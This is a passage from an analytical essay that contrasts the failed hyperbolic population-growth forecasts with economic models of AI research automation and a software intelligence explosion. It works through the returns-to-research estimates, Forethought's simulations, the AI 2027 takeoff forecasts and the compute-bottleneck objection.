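Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. The UN's population figure for 2026 is above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The growth rate is a clearer test, since the curve implies growth of less than 0.4% in 2026 and Statistics Times gives the UN's projection as 0.83%. The fitted date has also moved. *The Mathematics of Population Growth* (Yakovenko, 2024) used data up to 2022 and put the singularity in 2026, four years earlier than the version with data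 up to 2023. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late, an error that is small on the scale of human history but large for anyone planning pensions or schools.

### How the two readings did

Reading the 1960 singularity as a sign of coming change was right in an important respect. Population growth had been accelerating, with interruptions, for thousands of years, and it stopped accelerating within a lifetime of the critical time. The main causes of growth also changed. For most of history the food supply limited the number of people, but now the number of children that parents want matters more. An exponential fitted in 1960 would not have indicated either change.

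The singularity's date was a much weaker guide to when the regime would change. The growth rate peaked about sixty years before 2026, so nearly all the time between the paper's publication and its doomsday came after the change. A government that used 2026 as its deadline would have prepared half a century late. Johansen and Sornette's subsequent estimate of 2052 was even further from the change.

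The formula also couldn't identify the kind of change, because it contains only the number of people. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which named fertility as what would have to change. Its authors didn't foresee that fertility would fall so far without their control mechanism.

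A more recent version of the signal reading is less specific about what will change. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted hyperbolas to two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, and obtained singularities in 2029 and 2027. Korotayev interprets these dates as the point after which change will gradually slow down, and notes that they are close to the population date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of turning points will tend to get denser towards the date it was compiled. Judging by population, the slowdown can also begin decades before the singularity.

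The date depends on the choice of data and curve. Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 began only around 1700, when growth suddenly became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve that fits the earlier data has its singularity in 3130. Using that curve, Elizabeth I would have missed the 2026 date by about eleven centuries, rather than the 110 years that von Foerster and colleagues claimed. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, finds that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

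The sceptics have a strong case against the date but a weaker one against the acceleration. Population growth did speed up, and Kremer's evidence from isolated regions supports a proposed cause. The mistake was to assume that this cause would keep operating at income levels no society had yet reached.

The extreme outcome didn't happen in any form. The population has grown 2.75-fold since 1960, less than one and a half doublings, and even at the UN's projected peak it would not have doubled twice. Even steady growth at the 1960s rate of 2% a year would have produced only about 11 billion people by 2026. The ceiling on growth was far below the level at which the outcome would have been extreme.

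### Could the loop start again?

Some writers on AI think the loop has only been interrupted. In their account, people had ideas, ideas raised output, and extra output supported more people, until richer families stopped having more children. Output kept growing, and much of it went into machines. But a tractor can replace a farm worker and can't invent anything, so the supply of new ideas still depended on the number of people. This would explain why the world economy stopped accelerating at about the same time as the population.

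AI could make extra output lead to extra researchers again, if money can buy computing power and computing power can do research. The AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people, as long as spending more on them produced more research. They would also avoid the limit that stopped population growth, because a company can copy an AI system much faster than a family can raise a child, and has no reason to want fewer copies as it gets richer. Some other bottleneck would presumably end the acceleration eventually, but the world could change a great deal first.

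This is a good reason not to conclude from the failure of the population singularity that an AI singularity must fail in the same way. It is a much weaker reason to predict an AI singularity, because it assumes that money will continue to turn into research as spending grows, and there is no direct historical evidence about that.

Ideas may also get harder to find. Kremer allows for this with a more general equation, dA/dt = g·p·A^φ, in which φ measures how much existing technology helps further research. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows at a constant percentage rate when φ = 1 and at a falling percentage rate when φ is below one. Even at φ = 0, the population loop still gives a hyperbola, with δ equal to α, or about two thirds by Kremer's estimate, because each gain in technology also adds people who do research. The old loop could therefore survive a severe decline in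 research productivity and still fail when extra output stopped producing extra people. Measuring only how quickly ideas were getting harder to find would not have shown an economist in 1960 why the loop ended.

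## How models of AI self-improvement come to diverge

The population loop depended on better technology producing more people to do research. AI systems that do research would shorten the loop, because a better AI system is itself a better researcher. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

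Good's argument doesn't by itself imply acceleration. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller margin, or take longer to design. A model needs assumptions about how much research each improvement takes and how quickly the improved machines can do it to produce a singularity.

### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year, and the same amount again in six months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years, which is the same kind of series as in the population example with δ = 1.

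Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out a more careful version, in which the AI researchers become more numerous rather than faster. The community of computer scientists has size N, which starts at 1 and at first contains only humans. A fixed yearly budget s buys computers to run artificial ones, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1:

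dN/dt = s·x

d(ln x)/dt = k·N

In the second equation, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set k at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dN/dt = k·(N² − 1)/2 + s

Once N is large, the N² term dominates and the community grows hyperbolically. At the starting price, a budget of s = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year. Solomonoff calculated that N becomes infinite after 4.62 years with that budget, 11.11 years with a tenth of it, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Solving the equation exactly makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. With a very small budget, most of the wait is for human researchers to make computers cheap, and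 each further tenfold cut adds only about 13 years.

Solomonoff also estimated when the "infinity point" would arrive. Hardware with the computing power of a human brain might have cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to s = 0.1 and puts the infinity point at about 2036.

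These equations assume that research never gets harder, so a given amount of it always halves the price of computing. They also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that this second assumption was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts in full detail, while human colleagues have to talk. Economists usually assume that research gets harder as it advances, and that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

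### When ideas get harder to find

According to Ord, several recent models of AI self-improvement start from a law of ideas that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of discovery. The exponent β is above zero and makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. Since the percentage growth rate is c·L^λ·A^(−β), each doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β if the number of researchers stays the same. (Kremer's φ is 1 − β in this notation.)

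With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained steady technological growth by a steady rise in population, and so in the number of researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time the number of researchers doubles. In steady exponential growth, cumulative research doubles as often as the number of researchers does, so r is also how many times technology doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

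To apply the law to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that each unit of computing power provides. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, then L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = c·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with δ = λ − β. It diverges when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above one. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies their combined output by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of research divides progress by 2^β. Ord notes that much earlier models by Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec used AI labour in the same way, to speed up improvements in hardware.

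Ord describes this as a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AIs become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on raising their own intelligence. That is reasonable if the first AIs can already do every part of the research, but if they can't, more copies may not help much.

### How r affects the speed

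Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the model fits infinitely many doublings into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of papers needed triples at each step in the slower case and rises by only half in the faster one, while the number of AIs doubles.

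When λ is one, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the consequences if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time to the singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years | none |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | none |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 12 months | none |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 9 months | 31 months |
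| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

The speed of progress changes little as r crosses 1. Raising r from 0.95 to 1.05 creates a singularity, but it only shortens the time to a thousandfold improvement from 12 months to 9. Whether r is closer to 0.5 or 1 matters more for the timing of that improvement than whether r is above or below 1.

An estimate of r also does not determine how sharp the divergence is, because δ depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. With r = 2, δ is 0.5 if λ is 1 but 0.2 if λ is 0.4. In the table's example, the smaller δ would delay the singularity from 3.4 months to 7.7 months.

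The starting speed also matters, since the critical time is inversely proportional to it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and thought that automating the research might cut this to a month or two. They reasoned that the computing power needed to train a leading AI system could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and could probably run millions within a few years. They acknowledge that the first copies may be slow. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

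### Estimating r from human research

In principle, researchers can measure r before AI does any of the work, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the human research effort behind it grows. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimate for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

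Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of around 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New abilities, which the efficiency figures mostly leave out, might double it again. Their best guess for recent software research was therefore 1 to 4. They lowered this range to about 0.5 to 2 because, with the stock of chips fixed, adding more AI researchers wouldn't make it possible to run more experiments. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*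 (2025) cites a similar estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Each adjustment is about as large as the gap between the measured values and the threshold, so the data give little indication of whether the true value is above or below 1. Forethought gives roughly even odds that the software loop can sustain acceleration on its own. This seems about right given the evidence, but the range is more informative than the odds. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes most of a century at the low end of the range and a little over three months at the high end.

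Much of the uncertainty comes from how Epoch measured research effort. For image recognition, it counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Someone who wrote one minor paper counts as much as someone who works on the problem full time, and company researchers who don't publish are left out. The count also misses changes in the average researcher's ability and in the computing power each one uses. If researchers were getting better tools every year, research effort grew faster than the headcount, and the true r is lower.

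Even small errors in measuring research effort would matter. Image-recognition efficiency doubled about every nine months. If r is treated as a simple ratio of doubling times, a value of 1.4 means that research effort doubled about every 12.6 months. If better tools and more computing power made effective effort double every nine months instead, r would be 1.

Epoch measured the computing power needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run it. Eth and Davidson cite earlier OpenAI work on image recognition, which found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. The similar rates make it plausible to use training efficiency as a substitute for running efficiency, but the evidence comes from one field in the 2010s, well before language models did any AI research.

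### Several loops at once

AI could also speed up its own improvement by designing better chips or running the factories that make them. Forethought estimates r for chip design at about 4 before accounting for physical limits, and gives a 65% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives an 80% chance for chip production, which would also need capable robots.

When the loops run together, their r values add. Total AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the quality and number of chips. Suppose that doubling cumulative research makes software efficiency and chip quality each double 0.6 times. AI labour then doubles 1.2 times, so the two loops accelerate together even though either would slow down alone. Technology and capital combine in a similar way in Johansen and Sornette's model of the world economy.

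*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Automating research strengthens both this technological loop between sectors and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, with numbers chosen to match trends in AI progress, the economy reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

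A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how automating 5% of the work could make a difference. Suppose AI and human labour combine with fixed exponents, so that automating 5% of chip research gives AI labour an exponent of 0.05. With an r of 4, chip research adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the total. If AI also does 5% of the work in the wider economy, and a fixed share of output is spent on chips, that adds another 0.05. Progress in software research with an r of 0.8 would slow down on its own, but these additions bring the total to 1.05.

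Software still provides most of that total, so much of the result depends on the assumption that AI does all the software research. The simulation starts by assuming this automation and does not predict when, or whether, it will happen. The infinity also requires that returns to research hold up at every level of technology and that extra output continue to fund more research. In Jones's equation, each improvement speeds up research immediately, with no minimum time for a round of the loop.

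Bottlenecks could weaken the loops too, if the tasks that AI can't do hold up the ones it can. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as task automation advances fast enough. This condition makes the economic result depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Automation that stayed at 5% of the work outside software might not be enough if the other 95% became the bottleneck.

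The six-year figure is probably less reliable than the general finding that linked loops can diverge when separate ones don't. In the software-only model with λ = 1, software that starts out doubling every six months reaches a singularity in six years if r is about 1.14, in twelve years if r is 1.06, and never if r is 1. Current estimates of r are much too rough to distinguish between these values.

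### What the modellers expect to happen

According to Ord, the people who build these models typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before the critical time.

Solomonoff had taken the same view in 1985, warning that when equations in science predict an infinity, they usually break down before reaching it. He thought the weakest part of his model was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. The fall so far had depended on a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more beyond those already in sight was a matter of faith.

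Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but that it seemed very likely the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the final eleven years. In his equations, the community reaches that size about six weeks before it becomes infinite. His forecast therefore depends on the model holding for nearly all of the eleven years, but only until the community has grown a hundredfold.

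Eth and Davidson also expect r to fall eventually, as software approaches a physical limit on what a fixed stock of chips can do. They suggest that society could control the pace before then by tightening restrictions when AI seems to be advancing too fast and relaxing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns. This could keep growth close to exponential even if r were naturally above one. Without such a response, they think software progress might well speed up until efficiency doubles every few days or faster.

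## The case that extreme AI progress survives a ceiling on software

Eth and Davidson expected r to fall as software neared its limits, but they didn't estimate how far AI would get before that happened. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They took a model that reaches infinity whenever r stays above 1, added a ceiling on software, and calculated how many years of ordinary AI progress could still happen in one year. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and of more than ten at about 20%.

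An ordinary year means a year at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, counting both better software and more computing power.

### The four inputs

The simulation starts when an AI company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Davidson and Houlden picture the company replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. After that the company gets no more chips, so all further progress comes from software. They say software has doubled when it improves enough to help research as much as running twice as many AIs would.

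| Input | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of ordinary progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Penalty for parallel work, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. In a survey, five human researchers gave overall estimates that imply a speed-up of about 10 times. Their estimates for the separate sources of speed-up, such as having fewer bugs, imply 28 times. Another estimate, 21 times, comes from interviews in which human researchers guessed how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than any of these, because weaker AIs will probably have made many of the easy improvements already.

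Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p is the penalty. At p = 0.3, twice as many researchers raise the pace by only 23%, partly because they duplicate each other's work and partly because they share the same computers for experiments. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on how much work researchers duplicate. The median for r comes from the image-recognition data and adjustments described earlier.

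One estimate of the ceiling compares the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, with the first AI able to do all AI research, which is assumed to take 10^28 operations to train. To learn as efficiently as a person, AI would then need to improve by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or two to six allowing for uncertainty.

Davidson and Houlden then listed seven ways in which software could do better than the brain. The brain may get far too little data for its size, and fixing that could bring a 10- to 100,000-fold gain. Better learning material could bring a 3- to 300-fold gain, and escaping biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain, a 3- to 100-fold gain. Together, the seven gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The pair cut the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains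 might overlap. That puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researcher. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so they treated each order of magnitude as a year of progress.

No measured gain in AI efficiency comes close to this. The largest they cite is a hundredfold fall over three years in the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Davidson has since accepted that this is a weak reason for doubt, because it measures how much less computing power developers need to reproduce an old ability. The ceiling depends on how much new ability they can get from a fixed amount of computing power, and that may have more room to improve.

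### What three years of progress would buy

Three years of ordinary progress would multiply effective compute by a thousand. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* expresses such numbers in terms of AI researchers. It suggests that once AI matches top human experts, each tenfold gain in effective compute could yield three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast, and a twentyfold improvement in professional rank, such as moving from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 50th best.

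A company with 1,000 human researchers would start the simulation with 30,000 AIs thinking at 30 times human speed. After three tenfold gains, it would have about 800,000 AIs thinking at nearly 60 times human speed, and their rank would have improved 8,000-fold. If the AIs were already as good as the best person in the world, that would be like becoming as good as the best person across 8,000 Earths. Redwood Research calls the conversion speculative and suspects that rank understates progress beyond the human range.

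So the three-year outcome would already be extreme, and it is well below the lowest ceiling in the table. A ceiling could prevent it only by slowing progress long before software reaches that ceiling.

### A median run by hand

Davidson and Houlden's simulation applies two rules each time software doubles:

next doubling time = 2^(p·(1/r − 1)) × last doubling time

next r = last r − (starting r)/(number of doublings from start to ceiling)

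The second rule makes r fall in equal steps and reach zero at the ceiling, where progress stops.

The ceiling is measured in years of AI progress, so we need to convert it into software doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months and supplying half of all AI progress, with chips supplying the other half. Software therefore doubled four times a year and chips contributed as much again, so a year of ordinary progress equals eight software doublings. The median ceiling of 11 years is 88 doublings away. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling from three months to 11.4 days.

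With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the first rule multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. By then r has dropped to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days, and so on. The last column of the table shows when the same progress would happen if software kept improving at its initial eightfold speed.

| Progress so far (ordinary years) | Software doublings | r | Next doubling takes | Time elapsed | Time at constant eightfold speed |
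| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 months | 3 months |
| 1.9 | 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 4.7 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 32 | 0.76 | 13.8 days | 10.3 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 40 | 0.65 | 26.8 days | 15.1 months | 15 months |

Because r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings, or about 15 of the 88. Acceleration ends at that point, less than five months in, when software is improving only a third faster than at the start. The company makes 4.4 years of progress in the first year, compared with 4.0 at constant speed, but this lead is gone after 15 months.

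### How much the feedback adds

The excess exponent in this model is

δ = p·(1 − 1/r)

which is 0.05 at the start of the median run. This is the weak divergence from the bottom row of the first section's table. If r stayed at 1.2 and there were no ceiling, software would become infinite after 11 months. By the time acceleration ends in the median run, software has improved about 26,000-fold. The cutoff formula, M^(−δ), gives 26,000^(−0.05) = 0.6, so a hyperbola stopped at that level would have 60% of its countdown left. In the simulation nothing special happens at 11 months. Progress has been slowing for half a year by then.

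The median run is only one case, so we should also check whether the feedback matters across the whole range of inputs. Suppose there is no feedback, so software jumps to its new speed, keeps that speed until it reaches the ceiling, and then stops improving. The jump has to be at least sixfold to fit three years of progress into one, because software has to make up for chips that have stopped improving. About 60% of the speed-ups that Davidson and Houlden sampled are that large. The table compares the rest of their results with the same calculation.

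| Progress | Fitted into | With feedback (Forethought) | At constant speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The headline result hardly depends on the feedback. Someone who thinks the singularity is an artefact can leave the feedback out and still get a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year, as long as they accept the estimates of the initial speed-up and expect software progress to continue at that speed.

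The faster outcomes do depend on the feedback. It roughly doubles the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months, and it is the only way to fit in ten years. But the feedback slows progress in the roughly 40% of runs where r starts below 1, so the two effects nearly cancel in the top row. The next table shows the same effects in single runs, all with an eightfold jump and p = 0.3.

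| Starting r | Ceiling (years away) | Starting δ | Years of progress in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 11 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| 2.4 | 11 | 0.175 | 10.3 |
| 3.6 | 16 | 0.22 | 15.9 |

Moving the ceiling five years further away has little effect when r starts at 1.2, because r still drops below 1 early on. Doubling r has a much larger effect.

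In the bottom row, r stays above 1 for the first 92 of 128 doublings, so the divergence dominates. Ten years of progress take 2.7 months, compared with two and a half years at constant speed. Without a ceiling, the singularity would come within two days of that point. The critical time is therefore an excellent forecast of when the extreme outcome happens in this run, even though software never becomes infinite.

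But the run also shows that the model leaves something out. At its fastest, software doubles in less than a minute. No company could train and test a new AI that quickly, so a different limit would have to slow progress before then. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which some of the software gains go towards shortening training runs, and found almost the same probabilities, but that version sets no minimum length for training.

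They also conclude that progress won't average 30 times the ordinary pace over a year unless there is a major paradigm shift, meaning a discovery that makes AI much more capable without a large increase in effective compute as we now measure it. This follows directly from the inputs. No run has a ceiling more than 16 years of progress away, so thirty years of progress can't happen in any of them, however strong the feedback is.

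### Are the inputs good enough?

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. One critic argued that it was far more elaborate than the evidence justified. For example, they guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could bring a 3- to 30-fold gain, and the critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or three million.

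Davidson agreed that this guess was especially poorly grounded and that a wider range would be fair. When he raised the upper limit on how far software could surpass the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. He defended the calculation because the simulation is only four lines long, and writing it out lets other people see what their own guesses imply.

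This is a good defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't make the inputs better. Uncertainty about the ceiling has little effect on the three-year result, but the result depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which is also uncertain. The speed-up estimate rests on small surveys, a simple formula and a judgement about how much to discount the survey answers.

The speed-up is also easy to overestimate. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes such a mistake in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026). His team's model of the years before full automation treated AI that doubled researchers' speed as if it would double the rate of software progress from then on, even though the remaining improvements get harder to find. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that speeds up research a millionfold would transform research today, but would have hardly anything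 left to discover if it arrived when software was almost perfect.

Davidson and Houlden addressed this with a version in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one was 59%, about the same as before, and the chance of ten years in one rose to 32%. That rise is misleading because they also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three years further away, since the simulation now started earlier. Davidson has said that the gradual version would give a slower explosion if the inputs were unchanged.

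The way r declines is also an arbitrary choice, and it greatly affects the median run. If r stayed at 1.2 until software hit the ceiling, all 11 years of progress would fit into ten and a half months. With the steady decline, only 4.4 years of progress fit into the first year. If r instead dropped to 0.6 as soon as the AIs took over, about 1.5 years would. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could worsen while software is still far from the ceiling, perhaps because large improvements need enormous experiments, or could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it. They offer no evidence for choosing a straight line between these possibilities.

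Another objection is that no number of average researchers could do the work of one genius, so greater intelligence can't be converted into extra copies. Davidson replies that researchers can make the conversion in small steps, by comparing someone slightly above average with a larger number of average people and then assuming that each further step in ability brings a similar gain. He admits that the model also unrealistically lets extra copies go on helping without limit, and hopes that the two simplifications roughly cancel out. Whether they do depends on how much superhuman intelligence helps research, which nobody has been able to measure.

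The model also doesn't describe what the AIs would do. It uses a single number for all of software, so it doesn't distinguish between inventing algorithms, generating training data and making AI cheaper to run. Davidson and Houlden list this as a limitation and say that, as far as they can tell, it doesn't bias the results in either direction. That may be right for the average result, but they can't use the model to identify which step would delay the others.

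### The faster forecast in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI improving faster than in Davidson and Houlden's median case. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and follows milestones to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. In Lifland's example, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months with a fivefold speed-up.

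This method doesn't require a direct estimate of r for every step, but it does require an estimate of how long people would take to build something no one has built. Lifland told AXRP that this was probably the method's biggest weakness. The estimates came partly from his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's ideas and partly from his own rough extrapolations.

Davidson and Houlden estimated that AI 2027's median forecast amounts to six years of ordinary progress in eight months, and ten years in 13 months. They put the chance of a faster explosion at about 20%. In the single runs above, progress after an eightfold jump is slower than the forecast when r is 1.2 and faster when r is 2.4.

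The AI 2027 forecasters have since replaced their model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which focuses on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better software gives AIs better taste, which lets them learn more from each experiment. The loop accelerates if a tenfold improvement in software raises research effort by more than the next tenfold improvement requires. This is the same condition as r above 1, but the forecasters used different evidence. They looked at how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range in other fields.

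They argue that taste is a more natural unit than Davidson and Houlden's extra copies. Taste is at least a skill that people can test directly, though current estimates still rely heavily on surveys and analogies with other fields.

The change weakened the feedback considerably. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, better taste alone makes each doubling take 20% longer than the last. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, ignoring the ceiling, the ratio between successive doubling times is 2^(1/r − 1), so a ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and a ratio of 1.2 to an r of about 0.8. The forecasters behind the more aggressive scenario therefore now have a median r below the threshold of 1, while Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 is above it.

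Even so, they think a fast explosion is possible. Taste alone is enough for acceleration in 38% of their simulations. The model also gives a 38% chance that progress from superhuman coder to superintelligence will be as fast as AI 2027's median. The second figure doesn't show how much software could do by itself, because better coding also helps and, unlike Davidson and Houlden, they let the company keep adding chips.

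In a mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project accounted for the time needed to train new models, which made the modeled explosion somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Lifland also raised his estimates for research taste after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation, which had the opposite effect. In the same update, the project found that AI had so far progressed at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. That supports the scenario's account of the approach to automated research, but it is little evidence about the explosion afterwards, because nobody can yet observe what happens to r when AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

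## The case that compute, data and experiments end the acceleration early

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the number of AI researchers keeps growing while the stock of chips stays fixed. Critics doubt that the extra researchers would achieve much. Nobody can reliably tell from first principles whether a new training method will work, so researchers train a model with it and measure the result, which takes computing power. A million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. They could plan their experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, if ideas keep getting harder to find, each improvement needs more experiments than the last and progress slows.

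Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. He presents it, and a more precise version that economists use, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), then argues against both.

### The cap on speed

The exact version starts from a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

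Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how heavily research relies on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute when ρ is zero or more, but not when ρ is negative.

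Suppose that K stays at 1 while AI labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. At ρ = −0.2 it falls to 0.25 when labour has grown a thousandfold and to 0.06 when it has grown a millionfold. The labour term eventually drops out, which leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the cap is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The table shows how much the cap depends on ρ.

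| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1,000,000 times the labour | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap somewhere between 2 and 100. Davidson treats α as less important, but raising the weight on compute from a half to two thirds lowers the cap at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

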